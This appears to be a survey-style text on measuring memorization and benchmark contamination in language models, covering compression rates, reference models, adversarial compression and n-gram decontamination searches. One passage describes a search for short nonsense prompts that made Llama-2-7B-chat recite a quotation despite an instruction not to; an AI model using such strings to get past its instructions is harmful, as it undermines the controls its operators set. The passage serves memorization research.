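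The gap grows with model size. On Wikipedia it was 0.333 points for LLaMA-7B, 0.566 for LLaMA-13B and 1.10 for LLaMA-65B. We would expect this if larger models memorize more text. But larger models also know more facts, which would widen the gap when those facts change, so the growth alone doesn't show that memorization is the cause.

Over all 83 months, going from 7 to 65 billion parameters cut LLaMA's average compression rate by 50% on Wikipedia, from 7.463% to 3.733%, but by only 10% on news and 9% on scientific papers. A better command of English or wider knowledge of the world should help with all three, so the much larger gain on Wikipedia suggests that LLaMA-65B had stored much of the wording of those 500 articles.

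Li and colleagues compared the text of different months and found an average difference of 0.98 for news, on a scale where 1 means nothing in common, while the Wikipedia articles changed only gradually. If outdated facts were the main cause of the gap, it should be larger for news. That was true of LLaMA-7B, whose gap was 0.398 points for news and 0.333 for Wikipedia, but LLaMA-65B had a larger gap on Wikipedia. Outdated knowledge may therefore explain most of the smaller model's gap, while memorized wording probably matters more for the larger one.

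The Wikipedia figure also averages over old and new passages, since a 2023 version keeps much of its earlier text. One could calculate the code length separately for sentences added after the cutoff. If a model needed many more bits for added sentences about, say, the Napoleonic Wars than for older ones, outdated facts would be an unlikely reason, and memorization of the older sentences would be a likelier one.

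### Testing only on new text

An evaluator who wants to rank models, and doesn't need to know how much they memorized, can leave out the older text. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) describe a benchmark that regularly collects newly published text for this purpose. They tested 80 base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions, on text from July 2026. The text covers 14 categories with 500 samples each, including fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, five kinds of scientific paper and five kinds of code and documentation. Tan and colleagues cut every sample to at most 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenizers, so that all models compress the same text.

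The best model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, had an average compression rate of 6.00%. Rates fell with model size, and a simple curve accounts for 91.5% of the variation between models:

compression rate = 3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328

Here P is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 8.5% for a model with one billion parameters, 7.1% for eight billion and 6.5% for 32 billion.

LLaMA-65B's rate on Wikipedia articles from 2017 to 2022 was 3.573%, about half the lowest rate that any of the 80 models reached on new English encyclopedia text, 6.98%. The two tests used different articles and excerpt lengths, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, a model released in early 2023 is unlikely to predict unfamiliar encyclopedia prose twice as well as the best model in the 2026 test, so memorized wording is a better explanation for LLaMA-65B's low rate.

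Tan and colleagues include neither a classical compressor nor text from before the models' cutoffs. These omissions don't affect the ranking, since every model compresses the same text. Using only newer text reduces the effect of memorization on the scores, but without older text for comparison, the benchmark can't show how much any model memorized.

Without gzip as a baseline, it is also hard to tell why compression rates differ between categories or editions of the benchmark. Gemma-4-31B compressed C++ code to 3.16% and news to 7.46%. Much of that difference may come from code being more repetitive, since gzip also compressed code to about half the rate of news in Li and colleagues' data. If every model's rate went up in the next edition, gzip's rate would help show whether the new text was more varied. Running gzip on 7,000 samples would take very little computing time.

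A model may also have trained on text that appears to postdate its cutoff. Tan and colleagues point out that developers don't always disclose full cutoff dates, and that a model may have seen another copy of the same content. Later models may train on the benchmark's texts once those are public, so each round needs fresh text.

### Compression and benchmark scores

A compression rate is more useful to evaluators if it also predicts how well a model performs tasks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), using 31 models and 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, dated June to October 2023. The correlation between average bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect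 downward straight line. Scores predicted by a line fitted to the results were typically off by about three percentage points.

For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the correlation was −0.890. Tan and colleagues found a similar rank correlation, −0.884, between MMLU scores and compression rate on scientific papers and code across their 80 models. They did not adjust this result for model size, which ranged from about 0.1 to 36 billion parameters. Larger models compress better and answer more questions correctly, so size may account for much of the correlation.

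The correlation also depends on which text is compressed. It became much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. Replacing web pages with textbooks strengthened the correlation for MMLU from −0.890 to −0.930.

The benchmark scores may also reflect contamination. Huang and colleagues checked for this with Min-K% Prob, which takes the 20% of tokens in each test question to which the model gives the lowest probabilities and averages their code lengths. If even these tokens need unusually few bits, the model was probably trained on the question. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models had far lower averages than the other models on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The pattern suggested that their training data included practice questions from both benchmarks and test questions from MATH.

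The Qwen models' mathematics scores were generally higher than their compression rates predicted, as one would expect from contamination. A compression rate on new text can therefore help identify suspicious scores. But Huang and colleagues excluded the Qwen models when fitting the line for mathematics, so their reported correlation for that subject covers only the other models. They kept the DeepSeek-Coder models in the coding analysis, although these also scored above the line. They suspected that those models had trained on task-specific data but had no reliable way to check.

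This method can't detect contamination that affects all models equally. If contamination raised every model's score by ten points, the fitted line would move up by ten points and the correlation would stay the same. A strong correlation with compression therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean.

The relation may not be linear either. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation on the original Python benchmarks. They then tested a wider set of tasks and programming languages, after briefly training each model further to correct the format of its answers. This time, the logarithm of the score fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, so each fixed reduction in bits per character multiplied the score by about the same factor. They report a typical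 error of 0.057 for this logarithmic relation and 0.115 for a linear one, though the first figure may refer to logarithms of scores, which would make the two hard to compare.

A curve of this kind gets steeper towards the strongest models, so they lie above a straight line even if none of them has seen the test. An evaluator who fitted a straight line to look for contamination would wrongly suspect these models.

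Compression rates also provide little information about individual questions. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between compression rates and knowledge scores kept improving until the sample contained about three million characters. A rate based on that much text describes a model's general ability to predict and can't show whether the model memorized a particular test item.

### Model size, context and coding method

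All the rates above leave out the size of the model. A large language model's parameters would take up far more space than the compressed text, as Chinchilla's did, but a small network can beat gzip even with its parameters counted. On that measure, a network with 3.2 million parameters tested by Delétang and colleagues reached 17.7% on the gigabyte of Wikipedia, compared with gzip's 32.3%, although they had trained it on the first tenth of the same file.

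Li and colleagues and Tan and colleagues can leave the parameters out because they use new text, and a model's parameters can't store an article written after the model was trained. Including the parameters would also make changes over time almost invisible in relative terms. At two bytes each, LLaMA-65B's parameters take up about 130 GB, which would add 13,000 percentage points to its rate on one gigabyte of text. A rise of 1.10 points would then be a relative increase of less than 0.01%, instead of 31%.

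The amount of context also affects compression rates. When Delétang and colleagues cut the Wikipedia file into short pieces, the rate of the classical compressor LZMA2 worsened from 23.0% to 50.0%, a larger change than gzip's. Li and colleagues at first gave their models separate chunks of about 2,000 tokens. When they let the chunks overlap, so that each new token had more text before it, Llama-2-7B's rate on Wikipedia in 2023 fell from 7.539% to 7.283%. That drop of 0.256 points is larger than the model's 0.219-point gap between the two periods. A comparison over time is therefore meaningful only if the evaluator uses the same settings for both periods.

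Haddadi and Teahan compressed 100 MB samples in eight languages with Llama-3.2-1B and several classical programs. Their results seem to contradict the idea that language models are the better predictors. The table shows the average rates for three English samples and for one sample in each of the seven other languages.

| Program | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| zlib | 32.0% | 30.6% |
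| LZMA | 21.6% | 19.0% |
| PPM | 21.5% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.0% | 35.1% |

Outside English, the language model did worse even than zlib. On Hindi stories its rate was 32.2%, compared with 8.8% for LZMA.

But the method put the model at a disadvantage. To save memory and time, Haddadi and Teahan rounded its parameters to 4 bits and gave it only 512 tokens of context, while LZMA could find repetitions much further back. Their program also ranked the possible next tokens by probability, recorded the rank of the right one, and compressed these ranks with bzip2, another classical program, instead of using arithmetic coding. This discards most of the information in the probabilities. A token ranked first gets the same number whether the model gave it a probability of 30% or 99%, although the ideal code lengths would be 1.74 and 0.01 bits.

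Tan and colleagues calculated ideal code lengths for the same model and got compression rates of 8.98% on English encyclopedia articles and 9.50% on articles in other languages. Haddadi and Teahan's rate on English Wikipedia was 27.99%. The texts differ, but probably not enough to explain a threefold gap, so most of it must come from how Haddadi and Teahan ran the model and coded its output. Their result is good evidence that their program is a poor compressor, but only weak evidence that gzip or LZMA predicts Hindi better than a language model does.

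Some small models have trouble with languages other than English. In the July 2026 test, Falcon-H1-0.5B had a rate of 10.53% on English encyclopedia articles and 18.95% on those in other languages. A model that predicts a language this poorly has probably memorized little text in it, so a small gap at its cutoff would not be evidence about larger models trained on the same data.

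## Defining memorization as compression beyond a reference model

The change in a model's compression rate at its training cutoff mixes memorized wording with outdated knowledge, and measuring it takes a large amount of text. To estimate how much a model has memorized of one particular text, researchers compare its code lengths under two models:

memorized bits = code length under a reference model − code length under the tested model

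The reference should have all the general knowledge that helps predict the text, such as grammar, common facts and arithmetic, but no information about the text itself. If the tested model needs fewer bits to encode the text than such a reference does, it must have stored something about that text. Nobody has a perfect reference for ordinary language, but researchers can calculate one for a language they invent.

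### An artificial language with a known reference

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, invented a language of 60 words. They divided the words at random into six categories of ten, labelled A, B, C, D, E and U. Every sentence has one word from each of A to E, in that order, and a U word either before or after them. This gives 2 × 10⁶ possible sentences, all equally likely.

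A model that has learned nothing gives all 60 words the same probability at every position, so it needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits per sentence. A model that knows the grammar perfectly has to encode only which end the U word is at, which takes one bit, and which of ten words fills each position, so it needs 1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits. Knowing the grammar therefore saves 14.51 bits, the most that general knowledge about this language can save. If a model encodes its training sentences in fewer than 20.93 bits each on average, it has stored information about which sentences it was trained on.

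Such memory can save at most one bit per sentence. There are 100,000 possible combinations of A to E, and Wang and colleagues used 50,000 of them for training, each with all 20 choices of U word and position. A model that had memorized this training set perfectly would divide its probability evenly among one million sentences instead of two million, so it would encode each training sentence in log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits instead of 20.93.

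| Model | Training sentences | New grammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 35.44 bits | 35.44 bits |
| Perfect grammar | 20.93 bits | 20.93 bits |
| Perfect grammar and perfect memory | 19.93 bits | no limit |

Perfect memory saves only one bit per sentence here because the training set contains half of all possible sentences. A training set of ordinary language contains a tiny fraction of them, so memorizing a sentence can save far more. The last entry in the table has no limit because a model that puts all its probability on the training set assigns zero probability to every other sentence.

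Wang and colleagues trained three small transformers, the kind of neural network that large language models use. At first, the code lengths for training sentences and new sentences fell together towards 20.93 bits, so all three networks were learning the grammar. The smallest network's code lengths stayed close to that value. For the two larger networks, the code lengths later fell below it on training sentences and rose on new ones. By the end, the largest network encoded almost every training sentence in fewer bits than almost every new one.

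### Unintended memorization

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give a definition for any text. They start from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a text. For the first million digits of π it is tiny, while for a million random digits it is almost certainly about as long as the digits themselves. The complexity of a text x given a model θ, written H(x | θ), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it can also use θ. With θ as the reference and θ̂ as the trained model, the definition is:

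unintended memorization of x = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

This is the number of bits that the trained model saves for someone who already has the reference. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every text, so Morris and colleagues estimate both terms from probabilities. The first term becomes the code length under the reference. For the second, the encoder uses whichever of the two models gives the text the higher probability. The estimate is then:

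max(0, log₂ [P_trained(x) / P_reference(x)])

Apart from replacing negative values with zero, this is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that Koike and colleagues derived for membership inference.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the need for a reference model with a training text that contains a question about the value of 2¹⁰⁰ and the 31-digit answer. A program that treats all digits as equally likely needs 103 bits to encode the answer. A reference model that can calculate powers needs almost none, so the answer adds almost nothing to the memorization estimate, even if the trained model reproduces it perfectly. But if the reference model can't calculate powers, nearly all of the 103 bits count as memorization, even if the trained model calculated the answer.

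A model can compress a benchmark answer better than the reference does because it memorized the answer or because it reasons better, which is a serious problem for evaluating benchmark scores. Suppose the reference gives the right answer to a question about a train journey a probability of 1/8, and the tested model gives it 0.9. The estimated memorization is log₂ 7.2, or 2.85 bits. But the tested model may have seen the answer, or it may be better at subtracting times. Evaluators can rule out the second explanation only if the reference is as good at the task as the tested model, and they often test a new model because they expect it to be better than existing ones.

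### How much a model can store

Random data avoids the problem, because no general knowledge helps to predict it and the exact reference is known. Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so encoding it took 11 bits and encoding a sequence took 704 bits. To calculate how many bits a model had memorized, they multiplied 704 by the number of sequences and subtracted the trained model's total code length for those sequences.

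The models memorized small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the amount they memorized levelled off at a limit that depended on the size of the model. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. On average, models stored 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters (ranging from 2.86 to 3.94) and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision added only 9%. These figures are lower bounds, because models might store more with a better training method.

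If a rate of 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for much larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Models don't spread their capacity evenly over the training data; if this one did, it would have about one bit for every 500 tokens, far too little to recite anything. A benchmark of 1,000 questions with 100 tokens each, at 3 bits per token, would take up 300,000 bits, or about 0.001% of the capacity. A model of this size therefore has more than enough room to memorize a benchmark.

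Morris and colleagues then trained models on deduplicated web text. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a 64-token passage and checked whether it produced the rest exactly. Models trained on small datasets completed every training passage, but those trained on large datasets completed training passages only about as often as unseen ones. Reproducing a text exactly is therefore weak evidence of memorization when the text is easy to predict.

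The estimated capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter also fits the results from the artificial language. Recording which 50,000 of the 100,000 word combinations were in the training set takes about 100,000 bits, one for each combination. Based on their dimensions, the three networks had roughly 1,900, 29,500 and 208,000 parameters, so they could store about 7,000, 106,000 and 750,000 bits. The smallest had far too little capacity, the middle one barely enough and the largest more than enough, which matches how far each went below 20.93 bits.

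Morris and colleagues write that models memorize until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalize, whereas Wang and colleagues found generalization from the start and memorization later. The two results may be compatible, since Morris and colleagues mainly compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, while Wang and colleagues followed training on a single dataset over time. A model could learn general patterns first and still fill its remaining capacity with individual examples if the dataset is small enough.

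### Memorization as a short prompt

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, count a training text as memorized if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it exactly. Their adversarial compression ratio is:

ratio = number of tokens in the text / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that elicits it

To find a short prompt, a search program starts with five random tokens and repeatedly replaces tokens to make the target text more likely. If the model produces the text, the program searches again with one token fewer. If not, it searches with five more. The search may miss the shortest prompt, so the true compression ratio can be higher than the measured one.

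The prompts it finds often make no sense to a person. When Schwarzschild and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat for a famous quote and added "Iron imper", the model recited a quotation in full. After they instructed it not to give famous quotes, it refused the same prompt, but another short string of tokens still produced the quotation. Someone who only asked the model to complete the quotation might have concluded that the model had not memorized it.

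For Pythia-1.4B, the search found a prompt shorter than the text for 47 of 100 famous quotes. It found none for 100 strings of random tokens or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the model's training. The news result is good evidence that the method rarely raises false alarms on ordinary prose. The random-string result is less informative because it was almost guaranteed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 times as many ten-token texts as nine-token prompts, and each prompt produces only one output, so at most about one random text in 50,000 can have a shorter prompt.

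When the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase the quotes, the share that counted as memorized fell from 47% to 11%, so the method would miss most soft contamination.

Schwarzschild and colleagues set the threshold at a ratio of 1 but suggest that an ordinary compressor could set it instead. If gzip shrinks a text to half its size, for example, the ratio would have to exceed 2. This prevents a repetitive text from counting as memorized just because it is easy to describe. But gzip works badly for short texts. For example, zlib makes "2 hours 25 minutes" longer, which would lower the threshold for that answer to 0.69. When Schwarzschild and colleagues set the threshold with SMAZ, a compressor for short English strings, far fewer texts counted as memorized than with a threshold of 1.

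They also mention a third possible threshold, the compression achieved by a language model that has certainly never trained on the text. Suppose a ten-token prompt elicits a sentence of 20 tokens and 80 bytes, giving a compression ratio of 2. Encoding ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 156 bits. gzip would need about 640 bits or more for a sentence without repetitions, so the sentence counts as memorized under the gzip threshold. But a language model that had never seen the sentence might need only one bit per byte, or 80 bits in total, which is less than the prompt takes, so the third threshold gives no evidence of memorization.

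Text that follows a rule can look memorized if the reference compressor can't represent the rule. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that a chat model can count from 1 to 1,000 in response to a prompt of a few words, which gives a very high compression ratio. They set such cases aside because they are mainly interested in copyright. An evaluator who wants to separate recall from reasoning can't exclude them, because many benchmark answers follow from rules.

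### Why compressibility works for sets and fails for single texts

In *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a text alone can be used to predict how well a model will memorize it. They used open models with public training data. They gave a model 100 tokens from a training text, let it generate 50 more, and counted the edits (single-token insertions, deletions or replacements) needed to turn its output into the real continuation. Zero edits means an exact match, and 50 means almost nothing matches.

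For single texts, they tried both the zlib compression rate and the entropy of the tokens, which is the average code length per token when each token's probability equals its share of the text. Both correlated only about 0.6 with the number of edits. Entropy is limited because 50 tokens are too few to show which tokens are common. If all 50 are different, the entropy is log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits, whether they come from a well-known speech or a list of rare chemicals.

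Huang and colleagues then pooled all the continuations that had the same number of edits and calculated the entropy of each pool. For OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, they fitted this line:

entropy = 3.724 + 0.142 × number of edits

The line rises from 3.7 bits for exact matches to 10.8 bits for 50 edits, with a correlation of 0.945. Pooling didn't help zlib, whose correlation was −0.264, probably because its short window keeps it from using token frequencies across a large pool.

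The high correlation is less useful than it looks because it describes 51 pools instead of hundreds of thousands of texts, which removes most of the variation between texts. Assigning a text to a pool also requires running the model, so the line can't predict whether the model will recite a new text. Exact matches are also rare, so their pool is small and contains fewer different tokens, which limits its entropy. When Huang and colleagues divided each pool's entropy by the maximum possible for its number of different tokens, the trend reversed, with a correlation of −0.906.

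Another result suggests that the line isn't specific to memorization. Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis on LiveBench questions from after the model's training, which it can't have memorized, and found a correlation of 0.965. Some of these questions needed few edits because they were repetitive, such as a table consisting mostly of zeros. The number of edits therefore depends on both memorization and predictability, and separating the two requires a reference model.

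Predictable text may even be harder to memorize. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) trained models on random strings of letters and varied the entropy by making one letter more common. Models guessed the low-entropy strings more accurately at first but memorized them more slowly.

Huang and colleagues also used the line's starting value, 3.724 in the formula above, to judge whether a whole dataset was in the training data. They were right in eight of ten cases. In the other two, Wikipedia and a mixture of sources, the value was slightly higher for text outside the training data than for text in it, so no threshold could have separated them.

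### What goes wrong with gzip as the reference

Contamination can't affect gzip, but the gap between its code length and a language model's includes everything the model has learned about the language in general.

The artificial language shows how large this error can be. A single six-word sentence contains nothing for gzip to copy, so gzip would do no better than the naive model's 35.44 bits. A model with perfect grammar and perfect memory needs 19.93 bits, which is 15.51 fewer. Of that difference, 14.51 bits come from the grammar and one from memory. Using gzip as the reference would therefore overstate memorization more than fifteenfold, and the zlib ratio has the same weakness.

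The gap to gzip can still serve as an upper limit on the number of memorized bits, because a good reference should need no more bits than gzip. If a language model encodes a long text only slightly better than gzip does, it can't have memorized much of it. Such cases are rare in English prose, where language models usually compress even unseen texts much better than gzip does.

### The KoLMogorov Test

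*The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng et al., 2025) turns Kolmogorov complexity into a benchmark. A model receives a sequence of bytes, written as numbers from 0 to 255, and has to write the shortest program that prints it. The program must run without the model, so a model that has memorized a passage of Wikipedia still has to write the passage into the program and gains little from having memorized it. Memory would help only if the model remembered a short program for the sequence.

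In one example from Yoran and colleagues, a sequence of 74 bytes (592 bits) contains some arbitrary numbers, a few regular series such as 110, 113, 116, and a repeated stretch. gzip makes it longer. A language model with arithmetic coding compresses it to 416 bits. A program in a small language they designed encodes it in 320 bits, 181 of them for the arbitrary numbers. The series that starts at 110 takes only 24 bits, because the program specifies its start, end and step.

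Yoran and colleagues tested whether existing models could write Python programs that reproduce pieces of real audio, DNA and text of up to 128 bytes. They also generated synthetic sequences by running random programs in a language they designed, and trained models called SeqCoder on up to a million pairs of programs and sequences. The table shows how often a model's program printed the right sequence. "Size" is the average size of the correct programs divided by the size of gzip's output, so a value below 1 means the correct programs were smaller than gzip's output on average.

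| Data | GPT-4o, correct | GPT-4o, size | SeqCoder-8B, correct | SeqCoder-8B, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, 16-bit | 69.5% | 1.34 | 0.0% | – |
| Audio, 8-bit | 36.4% | 1.43 | 0.1% | – |
| Audio features | 83.8% | 1.33 | 0.1% | – |
| DNA | 50.3% | 1.73 | 0.0% | – |
| Wikipedia text | 54.2% | 1.94 | 0.0% | – |
| Synthetic | 44.7% | 1.65 | 92.5% | 0.56 |

GPT-4o's correct programs were larger than gzip's output on every kind of data. Yoran and colleagues checked 25 correct programs from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B for each kind of data and found that, on real data, over 95% just wrote out the input, sometimes in several pieces. A high share of correct programs therefore mostly shows that a model can copy 128 numbers without a mistake. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, performed similarly to GPT-4o. These models date from 2024, so their scores don't indicate what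 current models can do.

A model that compresses worse than gzip may still be able to reason. A short piece of real audio may have no short program that produces it, and Python code takes up space even when the idea behind it is simple. Yoran and colleagues compressed the Python programs with gzip before measuring their size, but acknowledge that gzip isn't well suited to this. gzip is also harder to beat on longer sequences. On 8-bit audio, its output was 97% of the original size for 16 bytes, 62% for 128 bytes and 40% for a megabyte.

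SeqCoder beat gzip on synthetic data. Yoran and colleagues had kept the test sequences out of its training data, so it must have found patterns in sequences it had not seen. That is generalization, but it isn't necessarily reasoning, because SeqCoder had been trained on sequences from the same generator and wrote its programs in a language with built-in functions for these patterns. It failed almost completely on real data.

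gzip is also easy to beat on sequences of this kind. A compressor that first replaced each number with its difference from the previous one would turn 110, 113, 116, 119 into 110, 3, 3, 3, which gzip could then shorten in a long enough series. No reasoning is involved in that. Better evidence would be a program that is shorter than the output of a compressor with such tricks built in, for a sequence unlike those the model had trained on.

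## Searching training data for word sequences shared with a test

An evaluator who has a model's training data can search it for a test question directly, instead of inferring from code lengths whether the question was there. Most developers look for n-grams that occur in both the test and the training data. They usually do this before training and delete the matching documents, a step they call decontamination. An evaluator can also run the search after training, to split a benchmark into contaminated and clean questions and compare the model's scores on the two sets.

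### The steps of an n-gram search

*MixtureVitae* (2025), a report on an open training dataset, describes a typical procedure. The developers first normalize the benchmark text by standardizing the characters, converting everything to lower case, splitting it into words and removing very common words. They then list every run of 13 remaining words, leaving out exam instructions and other boilerplate. They also drop any 13-gram that occurs in the benchmark's own training split, the questions its creators published for training. Finally, they index the remaining sequences, which occur only in the test questions, and scan the training data for them.

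The practice of searching for 13-word sequences goes back to GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tried to remove passages from the training data that shared 13 consecutive words with a test. A bug left some of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so they measured the effect on the scores instead. For that analysis they used sequences of 8 to 13 words, depending on the length of a benchmark's questions, and counted a question as potentially contaminated if it shared even one sequence with the training data.

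The choice of n matters most for short questions. Take the train question without its options: "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How long does the journey take?" It has 15 words, counting each time as one. Suppose the training data contains these three texts:

- Text A: "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the trip?"
- Text B: "A train leaves at 09:15 and arrives at 11:50. How long does the journey take?"
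- Text C: "A service departs at twenty to three in the afternoon and gets in at five past five. What is the travel time?"

Texts A and C reword the test question, while B is a different problem with a different answer. The table shows how many of the test question's n-grams occur in each text.

| Text | n = 13 | n = 8 | n = 5 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, new ending | 0 of 3 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 11 | 9 of 13 |
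| B, other times | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 11 | 7 of 13 |
| C, reworded | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 13 |

If one shared n-gram is enough for a flag, a search with n = 13 flags nothing, n = 8 flags only A, and n = 5 flags both A and B. Requiring a minimum share of the n-grams to match can correct for a small n. With n = 3, a 50% threshold flags A and B, and a 60% threshold flags only A. With n = 8, the 60% threshold flags neither. No combination of n and threshold flags C.

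Normalization can also change the result. Removing common words shortens the test question to about eight words, "train leaves 14:40 arrives 17:05 long journey take". That is too short to contain a 13-gram, so a 13-gram search would miss even an exact copy.

Short texts can also match by chance. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), a report on a theorem-proving model, therefore sets minimum lengths. A match between theorems in formal notation counts automatically only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. For problems in ordinary language, the whole statement has to match and contain at least 12 content tokens. The developers found 29 of their 2,137 test problems (1.36%) in the training data, not counting approximate matches, which they reserved for manual review.

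Contamination looks much rarer when developers report it as a share of training documents. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, reports that a search for 208 benchmarks matched at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the training data. In *FLUX* (2026), a report on another training dataset, 243 of about 62 million documents matched, or 0.0004%, but those documents overlapped with 517 test items, 322 of them from MMLU. The number of affected test items is more useful for judging a score, because a single web page can contain a whole exam.

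### Giving more weight to rare sequences

A search that counts every shared n-gram equally gives "How long does the journey take", which could appear in many exercises, the same weight as the much more specific "leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05". The Allen Institute for AI built a tool called decon that gives rare sequences more weight. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute used decon on its Olmo 3 models' data for midtraining, a stage between the main training and fine-tuning.

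To save time, decon looks up only a sample of each document's n-grams. If one of them occurs in a test item, the program checks the surrounding text to see how far the match extends. Sampling rarely misses a full copy. A copied question of 30 words contains 26 five-word sequences, so a program that looked at every tenth position would still check at least two of them.

A common way to measure rarity is inverse document frequency:

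weight of an n-gram = log (number of documents / number of documents that contain the n-gram)

The overlap is then the total weight of the question's n-grams that occur in the document, divided by the total weight of all its n-grams. In the train question, nine of the 11 five-grams include one of the two times. If these nine each have a weight of 10 and the other two each have a weight of 2, the total is 94. Text A shares seven of the rare five-grams, so its overlap is 70/94, or 74%. Text B shares only the two common ones, so its overlap is 4/94, or 4%. Without weights, the figures were 64% and 18%, so weighting makes A and B easier to tell apart.

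Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, publish the thresholds they used for a small language model from the carmaker Xpeng. They search with weighted five-grams and combine the overlap of the question with that of the answer:

score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

A document is examined further if its retrieval score is above 0.3. The document counts as contaminated if its combined score is at least 0.8 or its answer overlap is at least 0.5. People inspect borderline cases. If text A were followed by the full answer, its score would be 0.81. An exact copy of the question without the answer would score 0.75, so the rule would not flag it automatically. *K2-Horizon* describes a modified version of decon that also gives a lower score to a document that copies only the question.

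A question without its answer is less help to a model that relies on recall, so a lower score is reasonable. But it is still contamination, and the model could learn the answer from another document.

### Searching the whole corpus

An index of test questions covers only the benchmarks that the developer included. Indexing the training data instead lets anyone look up questions from any benchmark later. A common index for this is a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so a program can find and count them by repeatedly halving its search range. One tool that works this way, infini-gram, can also predict text.

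Suffix arrays take up a lot of space, so Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used an FM-index, which compresses the text while keeping it searchable. Their index is 44% of the size of the corpus. They searched large web crawls for questions from 24 benchmarks, checking what share of each question's short character strings occurred in the crawl. The highest contamination rate was 74.2%, for the arithmetic word problems in GSM8K. These rates describe the web crawls, and a given model may have seen less because developers usually filter web pages before training.

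The FM-index finds only exact strings, so it misses a passage if even one word has been changed. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) describes a search that also finds similar words. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. For the query "olympics gold medal", the program first lists words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It extends each of them with words similar to "gold", drops every two-word phrase that never occurs, and does the same for "medal". Dropping phrases early limits the number of variants to check, which could otherwise grow exponentially with the length of the query. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds.

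To score a phrase, the program compares each of its words with the corresponding word of the query. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the similarities of the word pairs, with 1 for identical words, the score is:

similarity = 1 − log_β [1 + (β^(1 − c₁) − 1) + (β^(1 − c₂) − 1) + …], with β = 10,000

The least similar pair of words affects the score most. In an example from Yoneda and colleagues, the similarity is 0.63 between "gold" and "bronze" and 0.85 between "medal" and "medals", so "bronze medals" scores 0.62 for the query "gold medal". Extra or missing words lower the score, but words like "the" and "of" lower it only a little.

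Yoneda and colleagues report that this search finds contaminated benchmark questions that existing methods miss. The search would probably match "departs at 14:40" to "leaves at 14:40". But it keeps the order of the words, so it would have trouble matching a paraphrase like text C.

Approximate matching also causes false alarms. It can match a question about a gold medalist with one about a bronze medalist, even though the two questions have different answers. The program lowers its threshold until it has enough results, so getting matches is not in itself evidence of contamination, and someone has to read them.

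### Estimating the effect on scores

To estimate how much contamination raised a score, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation Data Contamination in LLMs*, subtract the score on the clean part of the benchmark from the score on the whole. If c is the share of contaminated questions, then:

whole score − clean score = c × (contaminated score − clean score)

Suppose 10% of the questions are contaminated, and a model answers 90% of those correctly but 60% of the clean ones. Its overall score is 63%, so the estimated gain from contamination is three points, although its scores on the two groups differ by 30 points.

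The estimate also depends on how well the search works, because contaminated questions it misses are counted as clean and raise the clean part's score. Singh and colleagues found that searches miss many contaminated questions when n is large or when they ignore sequences that occur only a few times in the training data. They got better results from using only the longest sequence a question shares with the training data than from adding up all the shared sequences.

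In the IronLLM tests, leaving out the contaminated questions changed the scores on eight benchmarks by between −1.7 points (GSM8K) and +2.3 points (MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks). Yang and colleagues conclude that contamination had little effect on their results. This is fair for the overall scores if the search found most of the contamination. But the model could still have gained a lot on the contaminated questions themselves, because much higher scores on a few questions would barely change the total.

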